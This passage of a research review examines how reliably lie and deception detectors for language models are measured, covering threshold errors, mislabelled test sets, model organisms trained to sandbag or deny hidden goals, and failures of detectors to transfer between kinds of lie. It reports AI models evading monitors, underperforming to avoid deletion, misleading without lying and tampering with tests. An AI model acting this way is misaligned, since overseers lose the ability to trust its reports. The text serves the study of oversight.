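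An auditor who wants to lower a 10% prior to 0.1% therefore needs $u$ to be below about 0.9%. This means being more than 99% sure that the detector can pick up the kind of misbehaviour they are looking for, and the auditor can't get that confidence from unflagged transcripts.

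## How miss rates are measured and why the published figures can be wrong

A measured miss rate depends on where researchers set the detector's threshold and on whether they correctly labelled cases as misbehaviour. A threshold error is fairly easy to find and correct once someone looks for it. Labelling errors are harder to find and correct because whether a statement is a lie, for example, depends on what the model believes.

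### A threshold calibrated on tokens

The 4% miss rate in the earlier calculations comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). According to Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The rebuilt probe matched the published result only when Cooney and colleagues reproduced an apparent discrepancy between the method in the paper and the code released with it.

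The probe flags a reply when its average token score exceeds a threshold. To flag only 1% of benign replies, the threshold must be the 99th percentile of those replies' averages. The released code instead pooled the individual token scores from all benign replies and used their 99th percentile, so it compared reply averages with a threshold meant for single tokens.

Cooney and colleagues found that the detection rate on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2% after the correction, so the pooled threshold must have been too low. A threshold that is too high might seem more likely, because averaging evens out extreme scores. For example, if one token in 50 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the 99th percentile of the pool is 10, but a long reply averages about 0.2, so the detector would flag almost nothing.

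They do not explain the direction, but reply length could account for it, since a long reply contributes more tokens to the pool than a short one. Suppose there are 1,000 benign replies, of which 980 have 100 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The other 20 have five tokens each and average between 0.8 and 1.0. The short replies supply only 100 of the 98,100 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is just under 0.5. All 20 short replies average more than that, so the false-alarm rate is 2%. Flagging only ten replies requires raising the threshold to about 0.9, and the detector then misses a lie that averages 0.7.

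Whatever the cause, a threshold that is too low flags more benign replies as well as more lies. The 4% miss rate was therefore correct for the threshold in the code, at least on this dataset, but the false-alarm rate at that threshold must have been above 1%. An auditor using this probe cannot get both a 4% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught. They do not appear to have published a reply to the correction. Cooney and colleagues thank Chughtai, among others, for discussions and feedback, but we don't know from this whether he agrees with the correction.

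Even when a threshold is set correctly, a small change to it can greatly change the miss rate. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, allowing false alarms on 2% of neutral turns instead of 1% cuts the miss rate from 81.1% to 43.2%. Reporting detection rates at several thresholds would show readers how much the result depends on the threshold chosen.

### Is a labelled lie a lie?

Correcting the threshold does not change the labels, which may also be wrong. To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers have to show that the model said something false *in order to* change what someone else believes. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can show this yet, because the false statement may be a reflex or part of a role-play, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

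The point about reflexes comes from research on animals. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does this by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is closer to the opossum, since it has probably learnt a response to a name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

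A less obvious case is a model that summarises loan applications. It was rewarded in training for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of harsher wording without being aware of the reason, and the summaries could look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. A detector might catch every planned deception and miss every habitual one, so the miss rate from a test set that mixes the two may not apply to either.

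Role-play is a common way to get models to say false things. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether the documents in a facility are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that they were, but surrounded the statement with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as in fiction. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real.

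Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in deployment. All except Gemma 3 judged most groups of MASK prompts to be much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have raised a suspicion the models would not otherwise have had, so the results don't establish what a model believes while it is playing the role a prompt gives it.

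The same doubt applies to a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot, trades on an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe this way. Chughtai, who worked on that paper, is also one of the critics.

Finally, many test sets infer a lie from a contradiction. Researchers ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure and label the second answer a lie if it conflicts with the first. This assumes that the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed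 what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

That conclusion is plausible but not well established. The paper argues that Gemini wasn't merely obeying the prompt, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a weaker effect. But a model keeping up a lie would also stick to its story under questioning, so persistence alone can't distinguish a new belief from a lie.

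### What model organisms believe

Fine-tuning a model to misbehave doesn't fully resolve these ambiguities, because researchers know what they trained the model to do, but that doesn't tell them what it believes. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false at the time. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learnt to produce the sentence without any belief behind it.

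They reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms for evidence of the beliefs that the models supposedly lie about.

| Family | Trained behaviour | Evidence of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Performs poorly unless the prompt contains a password | Only the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Only the behaviour |
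| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 hidden behaviours and resists confessing | Only the behaviour |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | The word is absent from the training data, but the model may only have learnt which hints to give |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | The decoded text is absent from the training data, but the model may have learnt a direct link from code to behaviour |
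| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family | The test phrases are new but related in meaning to the training phrases |
| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | The assumption carries over to questions where gender matters only indirectly |

Cooney and colleagues judge that none of the seven model organisms offers enough evidence of belief to test a detector meant to support confident claims about beliefs. Their standard is demanding, and limited evidence of a belief does not show that the belief is absent. Still, the team that built the Sandbagging Auditing Games models wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Most of these organisms were meant for testing auditing techniques, and bad behaviour alone can be enough for that purpose.

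Even Gender Secret, the strongest of the seven, did worse in a new test. Cooney and colleagues asked questions that depended on the user's gender without mentioning it, and the version trained to treat users as female treated them as male 23% of the time.

Many model organisms also use Llama 3.3 70B as their base model, and its descriptions of itself are unreliable. With no hidden objective trained into it, the model still gave false confessions on 4 of 22 yes/no questions about its goals and training. Its answer was yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective".

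Researchers trained a version of the same model to exploit the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training), and it gave the same two answers. For this version the denial is false, so a test set would label it a lie and count a miss if a detector didn't flag it. But the ordinary model gives the same two answers and has nothing to hide, so the denial may be a reaction to the word "secret". Nobody can tell from these answers whether the detector missed a lie or correctly found none.

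On another set of questions, about four specific hidden behaviours, ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time, so choosing a better base model would remove some of this noise.

### When wrong labels make a good detector look bad

If a test set labels honest replies as lies, a good detector will correctly leave them unflagged and the test will count them as misses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labelled lies that are really honest, $m$ the true miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the mislabelled replies score like other honest replies, the measured miss rate is

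$$m_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,(1-f)$$

If a third of the examples labelled as lies are not lies, a detector with a true miss rate of 4% and a false-alarm rate of 1% appears to miss about 36% of lies. Most of these apparent misses are examples that the detector was right not to flag.

Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, may contain errors on this scale. One of its settings uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. An answer is labelled a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts but wrong when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the answer key. That model disagreed with the official answer on 20% of the questions, and classified another 8% as ambiguous and 2% as having no correct option.

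For Llama 3.3 70B's replies, the checker disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate in the answer key. But a label can be right even when the official answer is wrong. If the model believes the official answer and deliberately gives a different one, it is lying even if its answer is true. The 34% therefore indicates a problem but is not an estimate of $\varepsilon$. A related set of labels from another research group had far fewer problems, with 15 possibly ambiguous questions and one disputed label, which Cooney and colleagues consider correct.

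The problem also affects tests that aren't multiple choice. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check and still found the best labels hard to trust.

Wrong labels can also make a detector's miss rate look too low if the detector makes the same mistake as the labeller. Suppose every reply labelled a lie in a test set involves a fictional character, and every reply labelled honest is ordinary conversation. A detector that responds only to fiction will have a miss rate of zero, even if many of the "lies" were honest role-play. It may miss every lie that a model tells when it isn't playing a character. The formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that the detector treats mislabelled replies as honest.

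By contrast, a lie labelled as honest drops out of the set of lies used to measure the miss rate. If a good detector flags it, the test counts a false alarm. If researchers tend to overlook subtle lies, the remaining lies are easier to detect than the full set, and the miss rate comes out too low. In a post about their paper, Cooney and colleagues describe labels based on unreliable models as noisy in both directions, so readers can't correct published miss rates simply by adjusting them up or down.

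### Lies that researchers can prove

Careful labelling introduces its own bias. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. A lie that nobody can expose in any setting is either left out of the test set or labelled "honest", so the miss rate covers only the lies that researchers were able to prove.

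Let $g$ be the share of a model's lies that are provable, $m_p$ the miss rate on those and $m_u$ the miss rate on the others. The overall miss rate is

$$m = g\,m_p + (1-g)\,m_u$$

but the test measures only $m_p$. For example, if 60% of lies are provable and the detector misses 10% of those and 70% of the rest, the published figure is 10% and the true one is 34%. With a 10% prior and a 1% false-alarm rate, an auditor would put the chance of a lie in an unflagged transcript at 1.1% when it should be 3.7%.

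Medical researchers call this kind of effect spectrum bias, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. The pregnancy test that looks more sensitive at an antenatal clinic is an example.

For lies, the size of the bias depends on whether provable lies are also easier for the detector to catch. If provability and ease of detection were unrelated, $m_p$ and $m_u$ would be equal and the test would be fair. A researcher might, for example, prove a lie from the model's written reasoning and then test a probe that uses only the visible reply. It is an open question whether a lie that one method can expose is generally easier for other methods to catch, and Cooney and colleagues call for research on it. The two seem likely to be related to some degree, since a belief that appears plainly in a model's output in one setting is probably represented clearly in others, but nobody has measured the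 connection.

Another reason test sets favour easy cases is that they are easier to label. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest run by an open research group, reports that many of the test lies were factual claims that one could check without understanding the model's goals or intentions. A lie about why an agent chose one supplier over another is harder to label than a lie about a capital city, although it may matter more.

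A capable model could also make the figures too low on purpose. If it recognises that researchers are testing a lie detector, it might tell easily detected lies during the test and save subtler ones for deployment. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this behaviour in lie detection. They think it may be easier to study than other kinds of strategic underperformance, because researchers can verify whether a model has evaded a detector and so could train a model organism directly to do it.

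### Checking beliefs before testing detectors

Cooney and colleagues tried to build model organisms whose beliefs they could verify. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model edit the responses for consistency. They discarded any transcript whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then fine-tuned the base model on the rest with the system prompt removed. One resulting model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender.

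Because the training data included the reasoning, the model might only have learnt to write such sentences. The researchers therefore also tested some of the organisms on held-out tasks where the belief is useful but not asked about. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. The organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%, compared with 49% for the best of the earlier organisms. Organisms trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

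These results make a pure reflex less likely, but it is hard to say how much less. A model that fully held the belief would also score below 100%, because some questions can be answered acceptably without it. Without knowing what such a model would score, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from a missing belief. Even if a model acts on the belief in a translation task, the belief may not be active when the model denies having it.

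Selecting for visible reasoning also biases the results towards text monitors that read it. A monitor of this kind was the only detector that still performed well on these organisms. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, against 0.50 to 0.65 for the others, and Cooney and colleagues attribute part of its lead to the selection. The 13 organisms also cover only seven hidden behaviours on two closely related base models. Since their training data came from a prompted model, their lies may resemble prompted lies more than the lies of a model that learnt to deceive another way.

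Smith and colleagues accept labels based on written reasoning as sound for current models, which seem to need written reasoning for complicated deception. But these labels count deception that a model never writes down as benign, so a detector that responds only to openly stated plans could have a measured miss rate of zero. That figure would be useless if future models reason in code or without words. Nobody has a good way to label unwritten deception, so its apparent rarity today is weak evidence that it is rare.

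Other proposals also require researchers to establish what the model believes. One is to train a model on invented documents until it accepts a false fact, and then have it lie about that fact. The training sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the fact is implausible, so researchers still have to check that the model holds it. Another is to build detectors for any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples are then easier to produce, but researchers still have to decide what the model "knows" when it answers by reflex, plays a role or changes its beliefs.

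Miss rates can be measured more reliably for agents, because their actions leave a record that can contradict what they say. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test and then reports that its program works, the log shows what it did, though perhaps not why. A detector of test-tampering needs labels only for the tampering, so researchers can measure its miss rate without proving what the agent believed. However, a low miss rate for tampering would help an auditor judge only whether an agent tampers with tests, not whether it is lying about its goals.

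## Detectors tested on other kinds of misbehaviour

Even with a well-set threshold and sound labels, a miss rate applies only to the kind of misbehaviour in the test set. Auditors mostly need to detect other kinds, such as the lies a misaligned model would tell about its own goals, and nobody has a labelled collection of those. Several research groups have therefore built detectors using one kind of lie and tested them on another. Performance usually drops, sometimes to chance, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the detector and on what changes between training and test.

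### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues ran the same four detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on models they had trained to lie. For the instructed lies, they used trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it knows the answer. The model answers each question once after a system prompt that encourages honesty and once after a prompt that leads it to lie through pressure, role-play or a plain instruction. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stand by the lie if challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that rely on follow-up questions. The test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 replies from 64 honest and 64 lying prompts. Cooney and colleagues ran it on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

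The trained lies come from the 13 model organisms whose beliefs the researchers had checked. Besides the models with a secret about the user's gender and those that underperform at maths in English, the set includes models that invent citations about AI safety, flatter Anthropic researchers, promote themselves over rival models or dodge requests that could harm animals. All of them deny the behaviour when asked directly. The test mixes questions about the hidden behaviour with control questions of the same form that the model should answer honestly. For example, a model with a secret about the user's gender is also asked whether it knows the user's age or hair colour. The lie and the honest reply can be almost the same sentence, so the wording is of little use to a detector.

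Three of the detectors need training. The Apollo probe, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is named after their organisation, Apollo Research. The Did-You-Lie probe relies on a follow-up question about whether the model lied. It is trained on replies about which country a city is in, from models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. The third is the classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions. Cooney and colleagues trained new versions of all three for every subject model, including each organism, so a mismatch between the detector and the model's weights can't explain the results.

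| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. Cooney and colleagues present the figures for prompted lies as coming from the same two base models, but their per-model results for those models don't quite match. In the per-model results, the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.88 and 0.93, and the unrelated questions score 0.76 and 0.80. The drops are large with either set of numbers.

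The fourth detector, the text monitor that reads the subject model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies from the two base models. Cooney and colleagues selected the organisms for visible reasoning, so this score applies only to lies that a model reasons about openly. They also did not tell any model to keep the lie out of its reasoning.

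A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the detection rate is only 4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate on these questions were 1%, as it was on the text used to set the thresholds, a negative result from the Apollo probe would lower a 10% prior probability of a lie only to 9.6%. A negative result from the Did-You-Lie probe would lower it to 7.2%, and one from the reasoning monitor would lower it to 3.8%.

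A control experiment suggests that fine-tuning is only part of the reason the detectors missed these lies. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt about the user's gender, so that it told the same lie without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, while the unrelated-questions detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70. Both therefore failed on this kind of lie even when it came from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its weaker performance on the trained version is probably due to the fine-tuning.

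A detector that catches prompted lies about trivia may therefore miss other prompted lies. But the control covers only one hidden behaviour and one base model, so the relative importance of the two causes could differ for the other organisms.

### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes have the same median AUROC on trained lies, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is much lower. The difference must come from the threshold, which affects balanced accuracy but not AUROC. Replies to questions about hidden behaviour may score quite differently from the Alpaca text that Cooney and colleagues used to set the threshold.

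The AUROC limits what any threshold could achieve. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA}_{\max} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the trained lies this gives:

| Detector | AUROC | Best possible balanced accuracy | Actual balanced accuracy |
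|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a best possible balanced accuracy of 0.83. Its actual balanced accuracy was 0.85, so the formula is only approximate, but the threshold must have been close to the best one. On trained lies, the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.68 and the actual one was 0.52. Roughly half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52 therefore came from the probe separating lies from honest replies less well, and half from a misplaced threshold. This split is approximate because the inputs are medians over different organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe also separated lies from honest replies somewhat less well, but its threshold stayed close to the best one.

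Correcting a misplaced threshold is easy only if the auditor knows where to move it. The auditor could restore a 1% false-alarm rate using only honest replies from the new setting, but with an AUROC of 0.75 and the same bell curves, the probe would then catch only about 8.5% of lies. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy would catch 68% of lies but also flag 32% of honest replies, and finding it requires labelled lies. A negative result would lower a 10% prior to 9.3% with the stricter threshold and to 4.9% with the looser one.

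Most other studies of transfer between kinds of deception report only AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, justify this choice by saying that no threshold is comparable between the training data and new data. But if the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 were the only published figure, readers would not know that its classifications were barely better than chance.

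### Training on half the lie types

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers both prompted and trained lying. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and the unrelated-questions classifier both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. But its tests vary widely in difficulty. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary honest-versus-deceptive probe on several of them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on one where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie.

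One suggested reason for such failures is that researchers often train detectors on lies that the subject model did not write. A detector trained on such off-policy text might learn to recognise something other than lying. Hopkins and colleagues tested this idea by collecting on-policy lies in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model learns from its system prompt that it will be deleted if its rating rises above a limit, and then chooses a bad move. In another, a star marks the correct answer in the prompt's examples. The model then picks a wrong answer that has a star next to it and defends the choice without mentioning the star.

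Researchers collected about 200,000 labelled on-policy examples from eight model families, then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and output a single letter indicating whether the assistant had lied. Each detector was trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of lie types closed the gap, so on-policy data alone was evidently not enough for the detectors to generalise to new types of lie.

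Transfer seemed to depend on superficial resemblance. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the model's own earlier answer) worked reasonably well on other forms. Training on a setting where models deny an ability helped with the chess setting, where they also pretend to be less able than they are. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lies almost never detected sandbagging.

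Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the model may not know why it gave its answer. In the example with the star, the part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about the star's influence, so the model would be making up a plausible reason without hiding the real one. Fine-tuning can't teach a model to report information it can't access. This explanation fits the finding that models without fine-tuning did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. But Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, which would produce the same difference.

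The other two explanations are that some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, and that playing a role may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues had already raised both doubts about the labels. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in a setting that tests whether models judge a message differently when it is presented as their own, compared with a quarter overall. A detector trained on such labels could easily learn to recognise agreement or a change of context instead of lying.

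If a model lacks access to its own reasons, the detector's misses are real, and a negative result in such cases is very weak evidence against misbehaviour. If the labels are wrong because of reflexes or changed beliefs, some of the apparent misses are correct negatives, and the detector is better than its AUROC suggests. Hopkins and colleagues did not test which explanation holds. However, relabelling mostly affected the sycophancy settings, so noisy labels do not convincingly explain the failure on sandbagging.

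### Lies by more capable models

More encouragingly, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to perform better on Varied Deception when the subject model was more capable. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. The rank correlation between a model's index and a detector's balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One interpretation is that more capable models represent their own honesty in a way that is easier for a detector to read.

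The trend is loose, however. Kimi K2.6 had the highest index of the 31 models (54) and Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest (14), but the Apollo probe scored 0.84 on both. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi and 0.74 on Llama.

The reasoning monitor improved far more, from 0.53 on Llama to 0.98 on Kimi. But its four lowest scores, all 0.60 or below, were for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before replying. Much of the improvement may therefore come from access to written reasoning.

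These results also cover only prompted lies. The two base models behind the organisms had indices of 42 and 46, towards the top of the range, and the other three detectors still did badly when the lies came from training. Cooney and colleagues leave open whether the trend extends to trained lying.

Hopkins and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those they fine-tuned, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no training as a detector. However, some of their prompt formats include the system prompt, which in some settings openly tells the monitored model to lie. They acknowledge that such cases would be trivial for a monitor with full information. A misaligned model's system prompt would not contain such an instruction.

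The labels may also raise Qwen's AUROC. GPT-5 assigned them after reading the transcripts and some extra information about each task, so a high AUROC partly reflects agreement between two language models on what looks like a lie. Many of the lies also contradict facts that a large model has learned, but a transcript in which a model denies having a hidden goal may contain nothing that contradicts the denial.

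Even taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 leaves room for many misses. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 1% of honest replies, the detector catches between 72% and 83% of lies. A negative result is still quite informative at that catch rate.

### Choosing what a probe learns

Some researchers have tried to improve transfer by changing what a probe learns from its training examples. Training pairs usually present the same fact after an honest prompt and after a deceptive one. Bajwa and Poesio trained several probes this way on Llama 3.1 8B, using 306 facts with the last five words removed. The best probes separated the two prompts perfectly on facts held out from training.

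Bajwa and Poesio then tested their probes on two other datasets. In AI Liar, each of 27 scenarios has an honest and a deceptive example with the same reply, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. The best AUROC on this dataset was 0.992. In Roleplaying, the situation and question stay the same while the replies differ, and the best AUROC was only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was easy because it resembles the training pairs, which also differ only in the prompt. A probe may therefore do well on a new dataset because the dataset is similar to its training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so model size may matter too.

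In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked at whether the activations lack the information a failing probe needs. They trained a probe on Roleplaying, again with Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on two other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 on misleading reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

To find out what had gone wrong, they used principal component analysis to identify the 100 directions along which activations on the Roleplaying data varied most. Probes trained directly on each new dataset, but limited to those directions, reached between 0.87 and 0.95. The directions therefore contained the necessary information, but the Roleplaying probe had learnt to use the wrong combination of them.

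Yoo and Skapars then searched for a better set of directions. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever direction most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, while still fitting the probe's weights on Roleplaying. About 15 directions were enough to reach 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, and about 14 gave 0.832 on sandbagging. This shows that good transfer is possible, but the search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and an auditor who had those could train a probe on them directly.

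The more practical version does not use such labels. A language model read the Roleplaying texts with the highest and lowest values along each direction, described the contrast and rated how well it was likely to carry over to other settings. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the labelled search. Performance improved least on sandbagging, which differed most from the training data. There the probe reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The experiment used one small model and one source dataset.

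Changing the layer that the probe reads does not seem to solve the problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that it did not improve transfer between deception datasets in two Gemma 3 models.

Natarajan and colleagues changed the prompts in the training pairs instead. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer and facts each accounted for less than 3%. They therefore wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

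| Training prompts | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| The best single pair on a validation set | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 types, chosen for each dataset after testing | 0.797 |

The highest figure is partly a result of picking the best probe after seeing the scores, because the best of 16 noisy results will look good even if no probe suits the dataset better than the others. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on one half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Some probes therefore do suit some datasets better, but identifying them required labelled data.

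They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types, to see whether knowing the type in advance is enough to choose a good probe. The matching probe beat the ordinary one on 12 of the 16 sets and was among the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. This is evidence that targeting helps, but matching by type is not a reliable way to choose a probe. The test prompts, like the training prompts, asked the model to practise the named type of deception, so the test was fairly easy.

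When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training pairs from the same research, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. An auditor who picked the pairs that worked best on one model could easily make detection worse on another.

The ordinary probe's worst result in Natarajan and colleagues' tests was an AUROC of 0.374 on questions from MASK, which means that it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about faulty software before two crashes. The probe flags the truthful reply. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may classify truthful replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The best targeted probe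 raised the AUROC on this dataset to 0.697, which is better than chance but still weak.

### Deception without lies

A lie detector can work perfectly and still flag nothing when a model misleads someone without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested he had never had a personal account, when he had.

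Berger tested whether language models can mislead without lying. For each of 97 questions, a model had to choose between an honest answer, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, no better than chance. These results show that some fairly small models can follow the instruction, but provide little evidence about how often a model would mislead people in this way on its own.

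He then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and ran all three replies to each question through them. He trained and tested one version of the probe on single statements, and the other on short dialogues with a question before each statement.

| Subject model | Probe version | False replies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
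| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With Llama and the single-statement probe, a negative result lowers the probability of a lie from a prior of 10% to 2.3%, but it lowers the probability of a misleading reply from the same prior only to 6.3%. With the dialogue version of the probe, a negative result lowers the probability of a misleading reply to 3.0%.

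Berger concludes that training on dialogues helps probes detect deception without lies. That may be right, but the two versions also differ in their test inputs, since the single-statement version leaves out the question. A sentence about predators, for example, is misleading only if someone has asked about hippopotamuses. The misleading replies also tend not to answer the question, so the dialogue probe may be detecting irrelevance, which a more skilful deceiver would avoid.

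These were truth probes, and other detectors have different blind spots. The Apollo probe is trained on prompts that tell a model to be honest or deceptive, so in principle it could respond to an intention to mislead even if every statement is true, but Berger did not test it. The Did-You-Lie probe relies on asking the model whether it lied, and a model that misled without lying can truthfully answer "no". What a text monitor catches depends largely on how its prompt defines a lie. The definitions that Hopkins and colleagues gave their judge include omissions and half-truths, and rewording a prompt is much easier than retraining a probe. But to catch an omission, the monitor needs information about what the model left out, and the transcript may not contain it.

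Berger proposes probes that compare what a model represents as true with what it represents the other person as believing. Such a probe would look for the false belief that deception is meant to create, whether or not the model lied to create it. Other researchers have found signs that models represent other people's beliefs, but Berger has not built the detector.

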